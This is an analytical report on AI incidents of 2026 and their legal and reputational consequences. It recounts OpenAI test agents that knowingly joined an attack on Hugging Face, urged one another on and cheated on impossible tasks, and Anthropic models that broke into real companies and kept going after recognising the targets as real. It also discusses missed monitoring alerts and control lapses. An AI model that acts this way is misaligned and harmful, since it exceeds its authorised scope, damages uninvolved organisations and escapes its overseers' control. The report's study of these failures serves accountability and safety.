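The agents' written reasoning, described in METR's August report, shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, often to help the other agents. This contradicts Fortune's July report (2026) that the AI did not know it was hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

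### Missed warnings

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By then, OpenAI had received several warnings of its own.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant this was |
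| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server had crashed, and someone had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server with tighter limits, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
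| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests that day and connected them to the attack on the 20th |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to realise that its agents were responsible. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Staff began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert on 19 July, but stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported all work with that family of research models shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found and stopped another version that it had not known was still running on its own computers.

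OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not use them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

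A better monitor might not have helped on 27 June, because staff had already found the message board and let the test continue. In their defence, apparent hacking was to be expected in a hacking test. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that describe these lapses slightly differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account on its website says "should have", which a lawyer for an injured company would be more likely to quote.

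### Anthropic's four intrusions

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environments.

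In the most serious case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model broke into the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as evidence that the setting was staged.

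The third intrusion, by an unreleased research model, began with a scan of about 9,000 targets. The model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these three incidents dates from April. Anthropic found them all on 24 July and wrote to the organisations three days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, and might never have known without Anthropic's search.

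The search had also missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR to review. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and, according to SecurityWeek, found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic says that checking the internet connection before the tests or watching the logs as they ran could have helped. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. None of these precautions required advances in AI research. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the four sessions involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given someone watching plenty of time to step in. One session ended only when the model used up its token allowance, according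 to Infosecurity Magazine.

### The developer and the tester

Irregular could say that it supplied only the test environment, while Anthropic chose the models and ran them without the filters that its customers' versions have. Anthropic could answer that a company selling test environments should know whether they are connected to the internet. Both arguments are reasonable, which suggests both companies had a duty to check. Checking would have taken either of them little effort, since it mainly involves trying to reach an outside address from inside the test.

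Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible policy for preventing another accident, because if two companies each expect the other to check, both may fail to. It doesn't settle who should pay for this one. A court could find both companies careless and divide the cost between them, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered would be better off if they could claim the full amount from either company.

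If several developers rent environments from the same contractor, one wrong setting can affect all of them, though the contractor can also correct it for everyone at once. All four of Anthropic's intrusions took place in environments built by Irregular. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has also mentioned incidents involving Irregular and said they were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

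### Grok's instructions

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during tests, but Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed after its release. In May 2025 it began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter review of such changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

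On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the cause was an update to the software around the model. The update was active for 16 hours and had brought in old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

xAI stressed that the underlying model was not to blame in July. That may be true, but it doesn't help the company much, since xAI also wrote and installed the instructions. It might reasonably say that nobody could have predicted "MechaHitler" from a line about political correctness. However, it could have tried the new instructions on a few thousand recent posts and read the replies, much as OpenAI now replays old conversations before it releases a model. xAI had also promised round-the-clock monitoring less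 than two months earlier, which makes the 16 hours hard to excuse.

### Which failures were avoidable

Most of these incidents combined behaviour that developers cannot reliably prevent with a lapse that they could have avoided.

| Cause | Could known methods have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Unintended internet access in Anthropic's tests | Yes, by testing the connection |
| No live monitoring of the agents' actions or reasoning | Yes. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere |
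| Staff letting the OpenAI test continue after an alert | Yes, with a rule about when to stop |
| Changes to Grok's instructions | Yes, by enforcing review and testing the changes |
| Unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on | Not every flaw, but further barriers can limit what an agent reaches |
| Agents cheating on tasks they cannot solve | Only partly. Training reduces it |
| Agents forming a group to help one another cheat | Probably not the first time. OpenAI had seen early signs by late May |

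Cheating comes closest to being a problem that no developer has solved. OpenAI says it occurs in all of today's most advanced models. Chen and colleagues' repairs made a similar fault much rarer in small models but did not eliminate it. A developer running tens of thousands of agents should therefore expect some to cheat. OpenAI also made cheating more likely by giving its agents impossible tasks, a lot of time, and no reward for admitting they were stuck. Its researchers found that agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board.

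Companies can sometimes prevent harm even when they can't prevent the behaviour that leads to it. On 11 July the agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers and shared them on the board within half an hour of uploading the file that exposed them. A person watching might not have reacted in time to stop that. But the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server about 11 hours later, and needed most of another 13 hours to gain administrator control across several clusters. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That response could have prevented most of the damage even if it hadn't begun until the morning of the attack.

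### Negligence or a shared limit

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons of these incidents are old ones, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and watching how credentials are used. Companies can follow this advice without a theory of how language models work, so it can be used to argue that the incidents were ordinary negligence. On this view, a company that leaves a dangerous test unwatched is careless in the same way as a laboratory that leaves a burner on overnight.

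Developers can reply that similar incidents have happened to organisations with different models, staff and motives. The UK's AI Security Institute exists to test such systems, yet agents in one of its own tests also contacted real people without permission. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the agents broke out through flaws in supporting software that the software's makers did not know about. If experienced testers keep being surprised, nobody may yet have met the standard of care that critics want.

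The evidence for this second reading is still fairly thin. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, although more have followed. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute were all running hacking agents without watching them closely as they worked. This lapse looks more like a bad habit across the field than a limit of the technology, and the court in *The T.J. Hooper* did not accept common practice in an industry as an excuse.

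The shared-limit argument seems right about the agents' behaviour but wrong about most of the consequences. It is strongest for OpenAI up to late May, when one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board, and weakens with each later warning. It is weaker still for the intrusions by Anthropic's models, which needed only an open connection and basic techniques. Anthropic first described these intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but noze reports that the company has since corrected that diagnosis. The Opus 4.7 runs give good reason to doubt the original diagnosis, because the model kept attacking a company after identifying it as real, and changing the network settings would not correct that behaviour.

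Anthropic's figures also show that an incident can be rare in any one run but likely across a company's many runs. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, a developer would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one in its next 100,000 runs. The true rate is uncertain, partly because the search missed a case, but a company that works at this scale can't plausibly treat such an incident as very unlikely.

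### How far to trust a company's own account

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them, and some of it deserves more trust than the rest. Hugging Face investigated the attack independently and reconstructed more than 17,000 events before it knew who was responsible, and the stolen credentials in its records matched those that OpenAI found. Nobody has independently confirmed OpenAI's list of missed warnings, but the company had little reason to invent facts that make it look careless. Its claims about how well its current safeguards would have worked deserve less trust, because they help its reputation and nobody outside the company has checked them. For example, in experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and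 software it uses for customers.

Companies also choose how to describe their models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described the main model in July as "pre-release", which suggests that it planned to release the model to customers. In August it described the model as a research prototype not intended for release. The change may reflect better information. Dubach argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently.

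METR's investigation is the best outside check so far, but OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment and says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators could not read everything, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied to its investigators, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

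The agreed scope also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether it responded well, and how training produced the agents' behaviour. A court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent would need to know at least the first two. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents and acknowledges that these investigations could take weeks or months.

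Outside investigators depend on being invited, which affects what they write. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Developers have a similar worry about being candid, since California is now using OpenAI's own count of its incidents against it in court. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only because it was preparing records for someone else to read. A developer that never searched its records would have had no intrusions to disclose and would have looked safer than Anthropic.

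## Studies of reputation among investors, customers and companies

If developers lose money when their systems look unsafe, they have a reason to control those systems even when nobody can sue them, but also a reason to keep quiet about failures. Researchers have looked for these losses mainly in share prices, while psychologists have asked people whom they blame when a machine goes wrong.

### How an event study works

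An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected without it. The researcher chooses a short window around the news, often three days, and uses earlier trading to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return.

Here β is how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its usual return when the market doesn't move. Suppose a company's chatbot leaks customers' records, and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day the news comes out. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the company's share should fall by 1.2 per cent. If it falls by 3.2 per cent, its abnormal return is −2 per cent. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the window, averages the totals across many companies, and tests whether the average is too far from zero to be due to chance.

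The fall in a company's share price after a failure reflects all the losses investors expect, including fines and compensation, so the reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other losses. If a company loses $50 million in market value, and investors expect $30 million in legal costs and $5 million in repairs, the remaining loss of about $15 million reflects lost customers and goodwill.

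The loss in a company's value beyond its legal penalties, which is attributed to reputation, can be very large or close to nothing. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through reputation as through legal penalties. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters' losses in value were about as large as their legal penalties, which leaves little for reputation. Investors who have been lied to will trust the company's next accounts less, but pollution harms a company's neighbours while its customers get the same product as before. A company that an AI agent hacks during a test is more like those neighbours than like the deceived investors.

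### Share prices after AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Failures of accuracy hurt the share price most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors may worry most about products that don't work for paying customers and least about unfairness to people such as rejected job applicants, or the accuracy failures in the sample may just have been bigger.

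In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a far larger figure, an average loss of 21.04 per cent at five American financial firms. They also report a loss of 0.13 per cent over three days across the financial industry.

An average of five numbers depends heavily on each one. Four losses of 5 per cent and one of 85 per cent would average 21 per cent, and the 85 per cent loss might have had little to do with AI. Even without such an outlier, if the five results had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 46 per cent to a gain of 4 per cent. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, but a bank that is already struggling may be more likely to have an incident.

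### An effect that lost its significance

Studies with larger samples also have problems, as research on cyber incidents shows. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) used newswire headlines to date incidents at 119 North American firms between 2012 and 2022. The firms lost an average of 0.89 per cent of their value over three days. This result was significant at the 1 per cent level in the standard test, but not at any conventional level after two corrections.

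The first correction is for volatility. News makes a share price jump around more than usual, so a researcher who measures the noise in quiet months will underestimate it. The second is for companies whose shares move together, because 120 incidents at similar firms contain less information than 120 unrelated ones. If the average correlation between N results is ρ, the uncertainty of their average is larger than the usual test assumes by a factor of

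√(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 120 events with a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 1.8. An effect that seemed to be three standard errors from zero is then only about 1.6 away, short of the usual threshold of about two.

The best estimate after the corrections is still a loss of 0.89 per cent, so they do not prove that cyber incidents are harmless to shareholders. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later preprint of the same research by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, put the average loss at 1.3 per cent, or $1.9 billion, from a data breach and 5.2 per cent in the health sector. It found no clear effect from ransomware, which locks up a company's files. These results are a good reason to treat the average from Song and colleagues' 120 failures cautiously too, although AI failures may differ from cyber incidents.

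An average loss of this size could still matter to some companies. In the earlier example, losing about $27 million in business per accident was enough to make a $1 million control worth buying, and 0.89 per cent of a $3 billion company is about $27 million. But some of the 0.89 per cent is legal and repair costs, so the loss of reputation alone would probably not be enough. The comparison is also imperfect because a company that hackers have attacked is partly a victim and may get some sympathy, while a developer whose own agents did the hacking probably gets less.

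Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that after data breaches, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. These companies' customers had their own money or records at stake.

### Investors and the release of ChatGPT

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines how investors reacted when a new risk became obvious, before most companies had had any AI failure. It sorts listed American firms by ESG score, which rates how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. From the day before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to ten trading days after it, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of firms did 2.9 per cent worse than expected and shares in the highest-rated fifth did about 1 per cent better, a gap of roughly 4 percentage points.

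The pattern was stronger among firms with more exposure to AI, and came mostly from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Options that pay out if a share crashes became relatively more expensive for badly rated firms, while analysts' profit forecasts hardly differed. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to demand a higher return for the risk of disaster at these firms.

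Every firm in the study had the same event date, so other news that fortnight could have produced part of the gap. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled slower interest-rate rises and American shares jumped. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore also looked at 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, and found that the low-rated firms did worse then too.

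Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology firms to focus on companies that adopt AI, so their results apply more to deployers than to developers. Over 2023 and 2024, an investor who bought the low-rated, AI-exposed firms and bet against the high-rated ones would have made about 55 per cent. Ceccarelli and Wang regard this return as the reward for bearing risk. It might also mean that investors had overreacted in 2022, in which case the penalty for weak safeguards was short-lived.

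### Developers without a share price

Nobody can run an event study of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI has no listed shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, months after it disclosed its intrusions. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their shares are a poor substitute, however. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its value, a $2 trillion company with a $100 billion stake would lose half a per cent of its own value, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary day's movement.

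Anthropic's public offering suggests at least that a record of incidents doesn't deter investors. The company priced its shares at $83, above its announced range, and they closed 17.1 per cent higher on the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value during October and November, but only after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares. Nobody knows what they would have paid if the intrusions hadn't happened.

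### Whom people blame

A company's reputation suffers only if people blame the company. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues warned that the public and juries might underreact to faults in automated cars.

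The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* also put most of the fault on the driver, but its punitive damages against Tesla suggest that it did not underreact to the company's role.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Niek Beckers and colleagues, 2022) provides experimental support for Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent the crash, but still blamed mainly the driver.

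People can blame a company more when there is no driver to blame. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked participants about crashes that were another vehicle's fault. Participants held the maker of an autonomous car more liable than the maker of an ordinary car in the same position, because they could more easily imagine what the autonomous car might have done differently. If the same holds for AI agents, a company that removes human supervisors may attract more blame, which would give it a reason to keep a supervisor just to take the blame.

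*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. A rejected applicant loses the same job either way, but an employer that cares only about public anger has less reason to check its software for discrimination than to check its managers.

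All these experiments asked for opinions about invented cases. Someone who is furious about a story in a survey may still keep using the product, and the people who choose AI suppliers for banks probably weren't surveyed.

### How shared blame weakens the incentive

When one AI system fails, people also think worse of other AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung report 13 studies with 3,724 participants about mistakes in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants were more inclined to expect a second algorithm to repeat a first algorithm's mistake than to expect a second official to repeat a first official's mistake. They also saw AI systems as more similar to one another than people are.

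This gives some support to Trout's worry about a shared reputation. Suppose an industry has five developers of equal size, and an accident at one of them would cost the industry $1 billion in lost business, split evenly. A control that costs $10 million and makes the accident 2 percentage points less likely would save the industry $20 million on average. The developer itself would save only $4 million, so it doesn't buy the control. Each of its four rivals could then lose $200 million from an accident it could not have prevented.

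Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that an incident involving any advanced AI could "trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that its own brand would suffer if it failed to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

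Companies that share a reputation have a reason to want rules that bind their rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position is sensible for a company that would lose customers by slowing alone, but it also lets Anthropic get credit for being willing to slow down when it may never have to.

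### Withdrawals and pauses

Companies sometimes withdraw a system or stop work after a public failure. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Peter Lee, the executive who apologised, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had missed this one, and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics.

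Tay comes closer than any later case to showing the effect of reputation by itself. Nobody had an obvious claim for damages over its vile messages, but a chatbot that praised Hitler embarrassed a company that sells software to offices. However, Tay had also failed as a product, and Microsoft's staff may simply have been appalled.

The decisions of 2026 have many more possible explanations. The table lists each decision with motives other than reputation that could have led to it.

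| Decision | Other possible motives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Repairing the test environment; limiting legal exposure |
| Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August | Finding out whether the same fault existed elsewhere |
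| OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models in September | An agent had just got past an internet filter; several governments were investigating |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so customers might have sued or complained |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters carried on 28 September. Any of the four decisions may also have come from conviction, since many employees at both companies believe that AI could be catastrophic.

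OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, before the public knew that it was involved in the attack, so public anger cannot explain that first response, though fear of it might. The longer pauses came after weeks of bad publicity, but also after OpenAI had learned how serious the attack was, which would have been a good reason to pause even without the publicity.

The pauses affected development, but ChatGPT and Claude stayed on sale, so the companies gave up time but not current income. Delay matters when companies are competing, and shelving a finished model is a real sacrifice. But caution can also be good advertising. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. If they are right, a company's reputation benefits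 from talking about danger, whether or not the company controls its systems any better.

### Broken promises and rising sales

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, although a company that feared for its reputation might be expected to keep its safety promises. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a pause by one careful company mostly helps less careful ones. The company paused some work that August without a pledge requiring it to, so the pledge was not the only thing that could make it pause.

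Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise with little public notice. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had dropped this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. It had recorded the change in a marked-up document but not in its main list of revisions, and customers who hadn't heard about the change couldn't punish the company for it.

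The February change did not visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. The Tech Portal's figures imply that quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.5 billion in the second quarter. In the third, when Anthropic disclosed its intrusions, revenue grew by another 47 per cent, to $16.96 billion. This was a much slower rate of growth, which thezvi attributes mainly to unpopular models, concerns about data retention and strong competition from OpenAI, though some customers may also have left because of the intrusions.

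OpenAI's revenue also kept growing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. The Business Times reported in August that revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Axios put the figure near $70 billion in late September, but a source told Reuters in October that it had reached $50 billion and might reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers.

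OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and told investors that growth had accelerated after the launch. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack. The agents had harmed another company rather than OpenAI's customers, and the study of polluters suggests that customers punish that kind of harm least. The attack may also have convinced some buyers that the models were powerful.

To separate reputation from the other motives, a researcher would need to compare similar incidents that did and did not become public. OpenAI's records might allow this, if California is right that the company told the public about only some of its losses of control. Publicity probably made little difference if OpenAI tightened its controls just as quickly after the undisclosed incidents as after equally serious public ones. If it acted only after the public ones, advocates of disclosure rules would have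 a strong argument.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its agents

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business, and shareholders can sue them if they leave out something important. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The risk section fills 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

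IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic says customers might sue it over an agent's actions even if they had configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves. Anthropic's contracts limit what it would have to pay, but it concedes that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident. An agent can run for days with deep access to a customer's systems, and might delete data or move money in ways that are hard to reverse. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company considers several legal questions unsettled, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service and whether an agent can bind its deployer to a deal.

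Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a large claim is. They are better evidence that it does not expect its contracts to remove the risk. They may also help an injured customer, because a company that has described an agent deleting data will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

Anthropic's shareholders have little direct power over how it responds to these risks. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The arrangement could protect an expensive safety decision from impatient investors. It also means investors who think the company has been careless can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

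## Liability in other industries, and how insurers treat AI

No developer of language models has yet lost a large damages case, so nobody can measure how such a loss would change the way it controls its systems. Economists have studied the effects of liability in older industries, usually by finding a time when lawsuits became more or less of a threat to some companies but not to others. They then compare the two groups:

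effect = change in the affected group − change in the unaffected group.

If accidents fall by 12 per cent among aircraft that a new law covers and by 2 per cent among similar aircraft, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 10 percentage points. The method only works if accidents in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without the law.

Whether a result from another industry applies to AI depends partly on what each side could have done about the risk and how easily people could trace the harm.

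| Industry | Could victims protect themselves? | Could the company they sued reduce the risk? | Could they trace the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing in general | It varied by product | Usually | It varied by product |
| Jaw implants | No, once the implant was in place | Hardly, because the supplier of the plastic did not design the implant | Yes, but the implant's maker was bankrupt |
| Small aircraft | Pilots could, passengers mostly could not | In new aircraft, but hardly in those sold decades earlier | Usually, because officials investigate crashes |
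| Childhood vaccines | Only by refusing the vaccine, which left children exposed to disease | Partly, by redesigning the vaccine | Often not, because unvaccinated children get the same illnesses |

### Research spending across industries

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that liability usually encouraged companies to develop new products, although companies often warn that it will stop them. The paper compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4 per cent of its sales on research would have spent 4.6 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design products that would get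 them sued less.

At very high liability costs, however, the effect was negative. That part of the result may matter more for AI, where one fault can reach millions of users. More research also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. And because the study compares different companies at one time instead of following a change in the law, it can't rule out that inventive companies make riskier products and pay more for insurance as a result.

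### Implants and the companies behind them

In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading American jaw implant. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending the 651 suits took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

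DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had led to the lawsuits, with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, the implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline, and not just a general loss of faith in implants.

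In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for medical implants they had no part in designing or making, and patenting recovered after four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not weigh this against the injuries those devices might have caused.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A few large developers supply general-purpose models to many small companies, which would go bankrupt after one large claim and leave the developer as the only defendant worth suing. A developer might respond by refusing to supply medical start-ups. But DuPont could not see what happened to its plastic after selling it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses and block them. Implants were also a negligible part of DuPont's business, so leaving the market cost it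 almost nothing. Some AI developers sell little except access to their models, so they would have more reason to stay in the market and make the models safer. Congress's exemption for suppliers would suit a developer that publishes its model's weights better than one that keeps control of them.

Lawsuits against the makers of medical devices seem to have done less harm to innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of suits, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category the suits concerned. Its applications in other categories did not fall, and those in the affected category recovered soon after the suits ended. Devices introduced during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones.

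This is probably the best evidence from another industry that lawsuits can improve safety as well as slow new products. Device makers resemble AI developers more closely than DuPont does, because they design the product that hurts people. But they also have to satisfy a safety regulator before they can sell it, so some of the improvement may be due to the regulator.

Between 1999 and 2019, the American regulator collected some reports of device failures in a database that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo also found that whether the public could see such reports substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. If the same is true of AI, the effect of a liability law will depend partly on whether developers have to disclose their incidents.

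### Small aircraft after 1994

Makers of small aircraft used to face claims over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent once most claims over a plane were barred. The fall was 13.6 per cent in the published version, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

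The makers cannot have caused this change, because they had designed and sold the planes long before. Pilots and owners seem to have taken more care once they or their families could no longer sue. They retired planes sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, so the planes probably didn't become safer just by reaching the age of 18.

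Economists call the pilots' earlier behaviour moral hazard, which means taking less care because somebody else will bear the loss. The study doesn't show that flying becomes safer overall when makers are free from liability, because it excludes the law's effect on the design of new planes.

Liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way, by making new planes more expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that makers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, which Nelson and Drews say cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying old planes, and they estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent. The United States also went through recessions in those years, so lawsuits may have caused less of the fall in sales than they claim.

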